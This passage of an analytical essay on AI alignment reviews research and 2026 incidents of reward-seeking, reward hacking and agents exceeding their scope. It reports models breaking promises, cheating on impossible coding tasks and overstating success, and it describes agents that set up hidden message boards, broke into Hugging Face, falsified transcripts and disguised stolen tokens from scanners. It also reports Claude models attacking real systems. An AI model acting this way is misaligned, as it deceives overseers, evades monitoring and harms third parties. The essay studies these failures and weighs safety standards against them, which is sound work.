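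Højmark and colleagues then repeated the experiment with honesty in place of coding style. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a file-editing tool, and then has to choose between keeping its word and finishing the job. It broke the promise at these rates:

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing and the leadership wants honesty (%) | Believes the reverse (%) | Measure |
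|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40 | 24 | 0.7 |
| Late | 87 | 9 | 4.2 |

Changing the belief roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise for the early checkpoint and multiplied them by about 68 for the late one.

The late checkpoint broke its promise about 87 per cent of the time even before anyone implanted a belief, so teaching it that the grader rewards finishing the task made little difference. When it was taught that the grader rewards honesty, it almost always kept its promise, even though the documents used to implant that belief also said that OpenAI's leaders wanted the task finished.

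In one transcript, which the researchers picked as a vivid example, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership objected to broken commitments. It concluded that the honest response was to report failure, predicted that doing so would fail the automatic tests, and made the promise while planning to break it. The checkpoints differed in a similar way on a second task, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports.

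OpenAI did not release these models, and their beliefs about the grader were false and sometimes absurd. The honesty documents also described situations much like the test. These documents probably made honesty more prominent in general, since both sets of documents made the early checkpoint break promises less often. On some coding tasks, the models rarely recalled what the documents had taught them, which could hide an effect.

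Even so, the result doesn't fit well with Foster's view that a trained agent mostly repeats what earned reward in the past. An agent with only habits would have no reason to change its quotation marks when it learns what a grader likes. The late checkpoint seems to have learned, more generally, to work out what the grader wants and do it. That makes it close to Turner's evaluation-child, though nobody set out to build one. Turner's warning about such agents still applies, but developers may need to do more than avoid designing them.

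The documents told the models what the grader rewarded, so following that preference is different from hunting for flaws. But on tasks meant to reveal reward-seeking, the o3 checkpoints searched for or read the grader themselves in up to a third of attempts. The early checkpoint did this too, so it is less clear that further training made the searching more common.

Pope can accept all of this and still say that gradient descent is not an adversary, but the results pose a difficulty for his claim that a training method should keep its success rate. One training run produced models with different dispositions at different stages, so a developer who checked only the early checkpoint would have had poor evidence about the late one.

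The measure also can't distinguish a model that wants the grader's approval for its own sake from a schemer that wants it to gain power later. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motivations close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible and carry different risks.

### Models that had learned to cheat

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting the way a task is graded. A model might learn to make the testing software skip difficult tests without learning to follow graders' preferences in general. Højmark and colleagues tested whether the two go together, using two models that Redwood Research had trained to hack. On one feature of coding style, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points for the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the hacking version. For Kimi K2.5, it was 2 points for the ordinary version and 15 for the hacking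 version. Coding style was unrelated to the cheating, so both models had apparently learned something broader than a specific exploit, though to very different degrees.

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied how far such effects spread, using reward hacking in production training. Højmark and colleagues summarise this and related work as showing that training on overt hacking made models misbehave more on prompts unlike the training tasks, because the models had come to treat the grader's approval as a separate goal from doing the task. This resembles emergent misalignment from insecure code, except that here reinforcement learning can reward the bad behaviour by itself.

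MacDiarmid and colleagues tested a remedy called inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that hacking is acceptable. The model may still hack, but doing so no longer defies its developers' instructions, so it is less likely to learn to ignore their wishes. Misbehaviour also spread less in the insecure-code experiments when the requests gave an innocent reason for the flaws. Inoculation prompting reduces the spread of misbehaviour but does not eliminate it, and later work found that the method can still have unwanted effects.

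Training that rewards overt cheating shows what can happen when hacking goes uncorrected, but it is a poor guide to how often ordinary training goes that far. The remedy is encouraging for Pope, since a change of wording can alter what a model learns from the same rewards. The spread to other behavior is less encouraging, because if one loophole in a coding test can change how a model behaves elsewhere, developers can't judge a loophole's harm only by what it directly rewards.

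### Why reward-seeking might spread

Training rewards many habits at once, and it isn't obvious why reward-seeking should become more common than the others. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers trait selection decomposition, a framework for quantifying the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

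A similar toy calculation illustrates the prediction. Suppose a model can succeed at a task either through a skill that works only in that environment or through a general habit of working out what the grader will reward. The skill starts with a hundredth of the weight of the model's usual unsuccessful behaviour, and the habit starts with a millionth. Each of 1,000 training steps multiplies the weight of a successful strategy by 1.02. The habit gains from every step, but each skill gains only from steps in its own environment.

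| Environments | Steps in each | Final share of the specific skill (%) | Final share of reward-seeking (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 99.99 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 500 | 33 | 67 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.02 | 99.7 |

*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion using an earlier mathematical toy model. In that model, reward-seeking can start out rarer and still dominate if the training becomes varied enough.

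But other habits work everywhere too, including doing what the user asked. If the grader always rewards doing what the user asked, that habit gains exactly as much as reward-seeking does. Suppose instead that in one environment out of 20, the grader rewards only something the user did not want. Over the same 1,000 steps, the ratio of reward-seeking to doing what the user asked would grow by a factor of 1.02^50, or about 2.7. If reward-seeking started 10,000 times rarer, it would still be thousands of times rarer at the end.

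So variety explains why a general strategy might beat a collection of narrow tricks, but not which general strategy wins. That depends on how often graders reward the wrong thing and how common each habit was before training. This answer favors Pope's view, because developers can improve their graders and choose what the model learns first. But the o3 results suggest that developers shouldn't assume they have done enough, at least in a run without safety training.

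The details of training also appear to matter in the way Turner expects. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents on more than 100 different sequences of tasks and observed them in over 250 unfamiliar environments. Salient features drove what the agents went on to pursue. This fits Turner's view that values grow out of particular experiences better than the view that an agent maximizes whatever its reward function measures. But in coding tasks, where a model can often see the tests it has to pass, the grader may be one of the most salient features.

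### Systematic and erratic failures

A model would have to be fairly consistent to exploit a grader over a long task. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), who include researchers from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, ask whether very capable models will fail by pursuing the wrong goals or by taking nonsensical actions that serve no goal. They give a model the same task repeatedly and divide its error into bias, which is the same on every attempt, and variance, which changes between attempts. They call the share of error due to variance the model's incoherence.

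If the right answer is 10, a model that always answers 14 has an average squared error of 16, all of it from bias. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half has the same average squared error, but all of it comes from variance, because the model's average answer is correct. The first model might be pursuing the wrong target, while the second seems more incoherent.

Hägele and colleagues found that failures became more incoherent as models spent longer reasoning and acting, on every task and frontier model they measured. The effect of model size varied between experiments, and they conclude that making models larger is unlikely to eliminate incoherence by itself. This favours the critics, because an AI that becomes incoherent during a long task doesn't fit the picture of a maximizer well, and would probably fail at many attempts to exploit its grader.

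It gives less reassurance about training, which can make even a rare, lucky exploit common if it scores well. The measure can also miss cheating if the researchers score a task with a grader that the model can fool, since a model that cheated perfectly every time would appear to make no errors.

Incoherence can also depend on what a model believes. Suppose for simplicity that every attempt in the broken-promises example was at an identical task. If a broken promise counts as an error of 1 and a kept one as 0, the share of squared error due to variance is one minus the rate of broken promises. The late o3 checkpoint's failures would then be 13 per cent incoherent when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 91 per cent incoherent when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A developer who saw only the second result might mistake the occasional broken promise for random error,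 when the model's good behaviour depended on what it believed the grader rewarded.

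## Cases in which AI agents exploited loopholes unasked

o3 was cheating on tests before anyone implanted beliefs in it about its grader. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates frontier models, gave it tasks in programming and AI research. One was to write a fast program for a graphics chip. o3's program instead searched the scoring software for the correct answer and returned that. It also switched off a step needed for accurate timing, so it seemed to finish almost instantly.

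METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that o3 cheated on tasks without being asked to. When researchers asked it ten times whether its plan fitted the user's intention, it answered "no" every time. On another task, METR ran each version of the prompt 20 times. o3 planned to cheat in 80 per cent of attempts with the original prompt, 70 per cent when the prompt said not to reward hack, and 95 per cent when it asked for methods the designer probably intended. These differences could be chance, but the instructions clearly didn't solve the problem. People who took METR's tests could earn money for high scores, yet METR knew of only one who had cheated in a similar way.

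How often o3 cheated depended heavily on the task. It cheated in 0.7 per cent of runs on one large set of tasks, but in every run of one task from another set, where it could read the whole scoring program. METR's scores gave o3 no reward, so METR inferred that it had learned to cheat in training and carried the behaviour over. o3 did not hide its methods, and METR considered the cheating fairly harmless. METR worried more that developers would penalize the cheating they detected and so teach models to hide it.

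### The argument that alignment is happening by default

In late 2025, an alignment researcher argued on a forum that models were mostly learning to do what their developers intended. Developers had kept adding reinforcement learning on flawed proxies, yet their models had become better at following instructions. The researcher had expected far more reward hacking and thought it was declining with each release.

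In one experiment, a simulated stock trader broke insider-trading rules under pressure, but almost never did so when its instructions strongly discouraged it. In another, researchers rewarded a model for passing a lie detector. The model's rate of lying fell from 25 to 5 per cent and the detector kept working throughout training, which is a counterexample to the fear that training against a test always ruins the test.

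The post's description of the models did not match several readers' experience. One had asked ChatGPT for quotations from a scanned document it could not read. ChatGPT invented some, then invented more when the reader asked for real ones. The reader could have accepted random mistakes, but thought these looked designed to please. Others considered this ordinary hallucination, since an invented quotation will naturally resemble what the user asked for. When the post's author repeated the request, one version of ChatGPT admitted it could not read the file. Another gave short, genuine quotations it had found online, without mentioning the problem.

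Another reader cited Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.5, in which the model cheated on impossible coding tasks 35 per cent of the time even when the prompt asked it to report that a task was infeasible. This is the stronger objection, because a model can invent a quotation without looking for any weakness, but it has to exploit a test that it cannot pass honestly in order to pass it.

### Rates in 2026

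Developers now publish such rates in system cards, the reports on abilities and risks that accompany new models. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, gives these figures for tasks with no honest solution:

| Model | Type of impossible task | Cheated, no warning (%) | Cheated when told not to (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 45.0 | 37.5 |
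| Claude Mythos Preview | Coding | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer | 24.0 | 31.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Operating a computer | 13.3 | 3.8 |

The newer model cheated less and responded more to the warning, as one would expect from the forum post. Anthropic called it the best-aligned model it had released, but acknowledged that it sometimes took concerning actions to get around obstacles.

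*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 per cent of attempts on an early version of one set of programming tasks. Nearly 2 per cent of sessions in a collection of real coding sessions contained severe cases of a model overstating its success or weakening the checks on its work. Rogero cites two studies that found that more capable models generally cheat more often, each with an exception for one company's models, and a third that found the opposite.

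### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret string, called a flag, as proof. The instructions ruled out other methods. But the test's makers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets cannot be broken into in the intended way, which means that many agents unknowingly started on an impossible task.

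OpenAI meant the agents to work separately. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They spread through its servers and copied private material.

Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out how to calculate their flags without breaking into anything. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym, and they believed that a grader would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. They hoped to find clues at Hugging Face about how this grader worked. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the grader. This interest was the main motive for about 60, while about 30 mainly wanted solutions or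 records of other agents' attempts.

OpenAI had no such grader. The agents could have earned full marks by submitting the flags they had calculated, but they spent days trying to defeat a safeguard they had imagined.

The agents knew the attack was not part of their task. One wrote that it was "outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." At least one agent refused to join and a few limited what they did, but such doubts rarely changed much. In about 1,300 transcripts, METR found at most six agents that considered alerting a human and none that tried to do so.

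About 7 per cent of the agents falsified small parts of their own transcripts as experiments. In the reasoning that investigators saw, they did this to fool the grader. Agents also reasoned often about evading automated security checks but rarely about evading people, though some gave malicious code an innocent description when they submitted it to Hugging Face.

The pursuit of a higher score explains most of this behavior, but not all of it. Some agents tried to inform the others by running experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempts. Many of them thought the grader would disqualify them anyway, so they had less to lose. An OpenAI researcher said the company had trained agents to collaborate in some situations, but the investigators did not examine whether that training caused the behavior.

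### Claude models in real systems

Anthropic's cases involved agents working alone. In four incidents, covering seven runs, Claude models entered outsiders' systems during hacking exercises. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them.

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. An internal research model broke into strangers' accounts, but stopped after identifying the accounts as real.

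Anthropic first explained the incidents by saying Claude appeared to believe it was in a simulation. It later withdrew this explanation, which had relied on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs. In the fuller assessment, Anthropic showed Mythos 5 the evidence from its run one piece at a time, and the model judged that 79 per cent of the pieces came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in about 1 per cent of its actions.

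Researchers also replayed parts of the run with stronger signs that the internet was real. At one point in the run, these signs raised the share of replays in which Mythos 5 acknowledged that the internet might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it went ahead about 45 per cent of the time with or without them. When told outright that the host was on the public internet, Mythos 5 stopped trying to upload the package by its original route.

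Anthropic concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment and no goal beyond the exercise. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident that these findings don't cover. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorized actions.

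These results partly support the forum post's claim that models obey once they know what people want. A reminder about which systems were in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90 per cent of replays when it was the last thing the model read, but in only 40 per cent when it came three turns earlier.

### Whether the fixes will last

OpenAI built a test modelled on the Hugging Face case. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, went beyond the authorized target in 48 per cent of cases, while its successor, Astra, never did. OpenAI's *Safety overview* describes a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in which Astra also received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour.

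The news site Transformer quotes Greenblatt, who helped investigate the attack, as saying that such a sudden fall looks like "whack-a-mole", in which developers suppress particular behaviours without changing what drives them. This is the old worry that a patched system will turn to the nearest unblocked strategy. When the UK AI Security Institute simulated the summer's incidents in its own way, Astra wrote malicious code for a project outside its task and invented identities to deceive the developers. The result gives Greenblatt's explanation some support without proving it, and shows that a model can score zero on one test and still show similar behaviour on another.

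### Selected cases and inferred motives

Incident reports are a poor basis for estimating how common such behaviour is, because companies miss some cases and decide what outsiders may study. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the outside investigators to examine only the days around the attack. The investigators did not assess whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and have the worst ones investigated.

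The incident rate in Anthropic's data depends heavily on which transcripts are counted. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no further incidents as serious as the four. Seven runs in 481 million is about one in 69 million, but many of those transcripts gave Claude no opportunity to do anything similar. An earlier scan of about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which Claude might have reached the internet found six of the seven runs, or about one in 23,500. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time.

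The simulation is the most relevant of these to a designer who wants to know what a model will do when it has the opportunity. But the newer models acted harmfully only after writing that their surroundings were simulated, which was true in this case.

Motives are also uncertain because investigators infer them largely from what models write while working. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27 per cent of answers when told that its reply was private, compared with 13 per cent otherwise. In a later test, its written reasoning led one of Anthropic's automatic monitors to judge the incident harmless. METR had too many transcripts to read, so the counts of motives rely on classifications by GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. This evidence may get weaker, since OpenAI reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol.

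### Whether the agents were adversaries

o3 meets at most half of the definition of an adversary. In METR's 2025 tests, it found ways to defeat the scoring software, which is a safety measure only in a loose sense, but METR did not report it adapting to new defences.

The Hugging Face agents meet every part of the definition. They tried one method after another to get past the check they expected. When a security scanner began rejecting files that contained a stolen login token, one agent planned to disguise the token. After OpenAI shut down an earlier message board, new agents set up others within days. The agents were adversaries of the grader and of automated security, even though most seem to have wanted only to pass. There is much less evidence that they worked against human overseers.

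Mythos 5 acted against outside services by repeatedly trying to get around their sign-up checks, but Anthropic found no sign that it was trying to escape oversight. Its instructions for the exercise were to attack something, so its choice of target is better evidence of recklessness than of a general tendency to look for loopholes.

Foster's view that agents repeat what training rewarded may explain part of the Hugging Face case. Rogero reports that OpenAI's models had been exploiting the same internal system for more than two months, including during training, so success may have reinforced the habit. Pope could also argue that these agents became adversaries because their alignment had already failed, which seems right, but the developers did not know it had failed. Anthropic's pre-release tests gave no warning of misalignment this severe, and OpenAI discovered its agents' activity only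 after it crashed the system. Developers who wait for evidence of an adversary before planning for one may therefore start too late.

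## Standards proposed in place of the worst case

No one yet has a method of training advanced AI that meets the worst-case standard, and developers keep releasing models anyway. Several researchers have proposed other standards that developers might meet sooner. Training on human ratings is a useful test case for these standards, because a plausible story of how it could fail is enough for it to fail the worst-case standard.

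### Low stakes and high stakes

Christiano himself relaxes the standard for one kind of situation. In *Low stakes alignment* (2021), he calls a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so that only average behaviour over a long period counts. This requires that the AI can't do anything irreversible before its developers can collect new data and retrain it. It may do badly on unfamiliar inputs for a while, but retraining will correct it before it does much harm, so developers don't have to anticipate every dangerous input.

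Christiano's goal is for an AI's total loss, compared with an aligned AI, to grow no faster than ρk√T, where ρ is the largest possible loss from one decision, k is the delay before retraining takes effect, measured in decisions, and T is the total number of decisions. If ρ is 1, k is 10 and the constant factor is 1, the total loss is at most 1,000 over 10,000 decisions, or 0.1 per decision. Over a million decisions, it is at most 10,000, or 0.01 per decision. This bound is proven only for a simple class of training problems that excludes neural networks, though Christiano expects something similar to hold for them.

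The bound also assumes a perfect objective, but human ratings are imperfect. In a low-stakes setting, training on ratings is good enough only where raters eventually recognise bad answers. Christiano warns that a world with strong safeguards against sudden change could still deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces each of which humans cannot understand". One reader later declared the low-stakes problem solved, but the experiments in which people approved wrong programs suggest that this was premature.

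In a high-stakes setting, a single decision can be catastrophic. Awestover's notes on Christiano's work describe a developer who has a slow, expensive detector of catastrophes. The AI may trigger the detector on artificial inputs during training, but must never trigger it in the real world. In principle, the developer could test the AI in every possible situation beforehand and penalize each catastrophe, but even chess has too many situations for that.

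A second AI can search for inputs that would make the first one misbehave, but it can't construct all of them. For example, it can't write a prompt containing the factors of RSA-2048, because no one has factored that number. In relaxed adversarial training, the second AI only has to describe such an input and show that the first would misbehave on it. High ratings on ordinary inputs are little evidence of how an AI would behave on these inputs, so training on ratings would need a separate safeguard.

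Christiano keeps the worst-case standard for high-stakes settings. A defender of the stricter standard can object that developers may misjudge which setting they are in. awestover imagines a catastrophe with 100 preconditions, each harmless alone, which is neither clearly high-stakes nor clearly low-stakes. Developers can also misjudge how quickly they would detect harm. OpenAI noticed its agents' activity in July only after that activity crashed a system. The best reply is that developers can make a setting low-stakes by limiting what the AI can do, but they must then show that the limits work.

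### Safety cases

Other industries use safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI developers use them to show that the probability of a catastrophe during a period of use is below a stated level, such as 0.1 per cent, with lower limits for worse catastrophes. The developer would list the unacceptable outcomes, defend each assumption about the setting (for example, that nobody can steal the model), and estimate the risk from each part of the system and from the parts acting together.

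Under this standard, a plausible failure does not sink a proposal unless it is likely enough to push the total risk above the limit. Clymer and colleagues sort the possible arguments into four kinds, which they illustrate with a robber who might steal a diamond. A developer could try each of them for a model trained on human ratings:

| Argument | Why the diamond is safe | For a model trained on human ratings |
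|---|---|---|
| Inability | The robber is an infant | Convincing for GPT-2, but not for models that have broken into companies' servers |
| Control | The robber is in jail | Possible, if the isolation and monitoring hold |
| Trustworthiness | The robber does not steal | Weak where raters can't tell good work from bad |
| Deference | The head of the security firm vouches for it | Needs an AI adviser that people have other reasons to trust |

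Training on ratings is supposed to supply the third argument. To make this argument, the developer would have to rule out that the model only seeks good evaluations, like Turner's evaluation-child. For advanced systems, this will probably take fundamental research advances.

A defender of the worst-case standard can object that the estimate omits whatever the developer didn't think of. Safety engineers have made the same complaint. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) reports criticism that safety cases give false assurance because they are hard to write and review well. After an RAF Nimrod aircraft crashed, the investigator Charles Haddon-Cave proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases", which would concentrate on how a system could fail.

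Clymer and colleagues propose a process much like a trial, in which an outside team argues that the AI is dangerous, the developer argues that it is safe, and a regulator decides. This gives the search for counterexamples an official role without letting a single counterexample decide the outcome. It also makes the developer's assumptions easier to challenge, though it doesn't solve the problem of unknown failures.

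The limit also has to be lower when people deploy many systems, for the same reason that Pope's 99 per cent success rate is too low for a whole industry.

### Designs that tolerate faulty parts

Holding every component to a worst-case standard may be unnecessary if no single component can cause a catastrophe. Clymer and colleagues compare such a system to a car with separate brakes on each wheel, which can still stop if one cable snaps. In their AI example, one model does the work and others monitor it, so several models would have to misbehave together to cause a catastrophe.

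If an agent and two watchdogs each fail once in 1,000 cases, and their failures are independent, all three fail together once in a billion cases. But if 1 per cent of the agent's failures have a cause that also disables both watchdogs, all three fail together about once in 100,000 cases, or 10,000 times as often. Watchdogs trained on the same human ratings are likely to share some mistakes, as reward models in ensembles did.

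Clymer and colleagues propose that developers list possible shared causes of failure, such as similar training data, a jailbreak that works on every model, or a trick the agent has found for fooling its monitors. After dealing with these, developers still have to show that the models aren't pretending to be aligned while they wait for an opportunity. This is narrower than asking whether any input could trigger bad behaviour. Releasing a system in stages also helps, because independent failures should become more frequent before they start to coincide, though shared failures may occur without this warning.

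The objection from unknown unknowns also applies to the list of shared causes, so Clymer and colleagues rate the argument's strength as only moderate. Intuitively, they find it unlikely that AI systems keeping one another in check would suddenly defect together unless all of them were secretly willing. The Hugging Face attack suggests that a common aim learned in training may be enough to make many systems fail together, though those agents were not assigned to watch each other.

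### Debate and its guarantee

The most detailed safety case for alignment is *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its collaborators. It describes an AI that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research with false results. The AI works in an offline data centre for about 12 hours and sends out a paper, and then the developers reset everything.

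The developers train the AI through debate, in which two AI systems argue over an answer and a judge rewards the winner. In the version Buhl and colleagues had in mind, a prover breaks its argument into smaller claims and an estimator assigns each a probability. Judging every possible argument and counterargument would take far too long, so the debaters follow one path through them. If both debaters are skilled, the result should show who would have won the full debate, much as one game of Go is evidence of who is the better player.

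Their case rests on four claims:

1. Training has brought both debaters close to an equilibrium, where neither could gain by changing its policy.
2. In any such equilibrium, the AI makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training keeps its error rate low during use.
4. Errors at that rate can't add up to an unacceptable outcome.

The second claim, which Buhl and colleagues call an asymptotic guarantee, is that an AI that does well enough in training is approximately aligned. It doesn't guarantee that training will reach the equilibrium or that any particular answer is correct. Training on human ratings offers no such guarantee, because it can reward convincing mistakes. Debate is supposed to prevent this by rewarding an opponent for exposing those mistakes.

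For the remaining errors, Buhl and colleagues keep a kind of worst-case assumption. They treat each error as if a competent adversary had chosen it, then argue that sabotage would require more errors than the AI can make. For example, an AI that takes 10,000 actions with an error rate of 0.1 per cent makes 10 errors on average. If sabotage requires 50 errors, the margin seems comfortable.

But an average of 0.1 per cent bad actions could also mean that every action is bad in one run out of 1,000. To guard against this, the sketch proposes debating every action, retraining the AI during the run, and releasing the final paper only if it passes several debates. The resets are meant to stop errors in different runs from building on one another.

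A more serious gap is exploration hacking, in which a debater avoids a winning argument so that training won't reinforce it. The debaters could then settle into mediocre play that looks like an equilibrium. Buhl and colleagues don't yet know how to rule this out, and they say that, with current techniques, the sketch can't support a strong case for alignment. They also accept that the low-stakes assumption probably won't hold for the most dangerous superhuman systems, but they hope early systems in careful settings could still do useful alignment research.

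UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* adds that an AI could cause harm without giving any wrong answers. Many tasks have several correct solutions, and a misaligned AI could keep choosing the ones that make a later attack easier. UK AISI therefore expects to combine asymptotic guarantees with evidence from models' behaviour and internal workings.

### Guarantees relative to a model of the world

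Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, stay closer to the worst-case standard. They doubt that testing can justify high confidence, because users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation. In their approach, a world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks that the AI meets the specification according to the model. The strongest guarantee is a proof that covers every input, and a weaker one is a proven upper limit on the probability of harm.

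How developers trained the AI doesn't matter under this standard. They could train it on human ratings and let it act only on outputs that the verifier approves. The ratings would be a poor substitute for the specification. On the paper's eight-level scale, relying on the intuitions of human judges ranks just above having no specification.

Critics doubt that anyone can build the world model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson cites the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars. Engineers used formal methods to check the landing software for internal errors, but this proved nothing about the landing itself. By one analysis, software accounts for about 20 per cent of the risk that a Mars mission fails. Dickson adds that a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while predicting the effects of a new virus might mean simulating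 the 36 trillion cells of a human body for years.

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that formal verification only moves the problem, since somebody still has to show that the formal model matches the world. He would rather spend the time working out directly what could go wrong.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that a model can be reliable without being exact. It might predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, which is enough if the danger starts at 60. A monitor can compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to a simpler backup system when they diverge. One reader of Dickson's essay also objected that the proposal was to answer narrow questions, such as whether a DNA synthesizer can make certain known pathogens, rather than to simulate whole bodies.

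This reply works best for machines with a limited job. A more cautious model allows more possibilities, so the verifier can approve fewer useful actions. The risk of error also accumulates. If the model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong at each step, a proof of safety gives 99 per cent confidence over 100 steps but only 37 per cent over 10,000. Developers can respond by approving the AI for short periods and shutting it down if they can't renew the approval.

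Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that theirs at least makes those assumptions explicit. They add that if an AI can plan reliably enough to threaten humanity, a sufficiently accurate world model must be possible. But an AI may need to predict only the results of its own plan, while the verifier has to cover everything the AI might do. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists the approach among its priorities, but notes that such models "remain challenging to construct".

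### Reliability, detection and relative power

In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), the computer scientist Boaz Barak argues for several layers of protection and doesn't expect a single insight or proof to make AI safe. He defines alignment as "robust reasonable compliance". An AI should follow clear rules exactly and interpret unclear ones as an ordinary person would, even when an adversary supplies part of its input. He measures compliance in "nines" of reliability. Commercial aviation, with about one fatal accident in 16 million flights, has seven. Barak thinks developers should be able to use more resources to get more nines for more dangerous uses.

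Human ratings could help teach a model what ordinary people find reasonable, but current training produces models that are far less reliable than aviation. On a deliberately difficult test, Claude Mythos Preview still cheated on 20 per cent of impossible coding tasks when told not to, which puts its reliability below one nine (90 per cent).

Barak also thinks detecting misuse matters more than preventing it. Suppose a model wrongly answers a dangerous question one time in ten. Someone who asks 50 times has a 99.5 per cent chance of getting an answer. But if a monitor has a one in ten chance of noticing each attempt, it has the same 99.5 per cent chance of catching that person. This assumes that the chances are independent and that somebody acts on the alarm in time. A defender of the worst-case standard would question both assumptions.

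Barak's most controversial claim is that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence, as long as aligned systems have more resources. He writes that North Korea, with the weapons it has now, might have ruled the world 200 years ago, but today other countries contain it. A defender of worst-case standards can reply that AI systems are less independent of one another than countries are, and a flaw in a common training method could make many of them unaligned at once. Barak accepts that safety isn't guaranteed. He also agrees with defenders that AI needs to withstand adversaries, and says that nobody yet knows how to make it do so.

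### What developers and institutes ask for in 2026

Company policies are closer to safety cases than to the worst-case standard. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) specified the safeguards needed to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level as models became more capable. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pausing if it couldn't put those safeguards in place in time. GovAI adds that such frameworks have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

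Anthropic substantially rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. The version that took effect in July 2026 has rules for writing and publishing Risk Reports and for having outsiders review them. Anthropic reports that since April, the trust that helps govern the company has been able to request such a review and approve the choice of reviewers. Outside review partly meets Clymer and colleagues' recommendation for a trial, though Anthropic still writes the report.

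The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has funded work towards guaranteed safe AI since 2024. It originally hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through verified "gatekeepers". By May 2026, Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, thought timely international agreement was less likely. The agency has moved £18 million into tools for mathematical modelling and proof, and will apply them first to cybersecurity. Ammann expects that as AI finds more of the proofs, trust will depend mainly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will still have to check.
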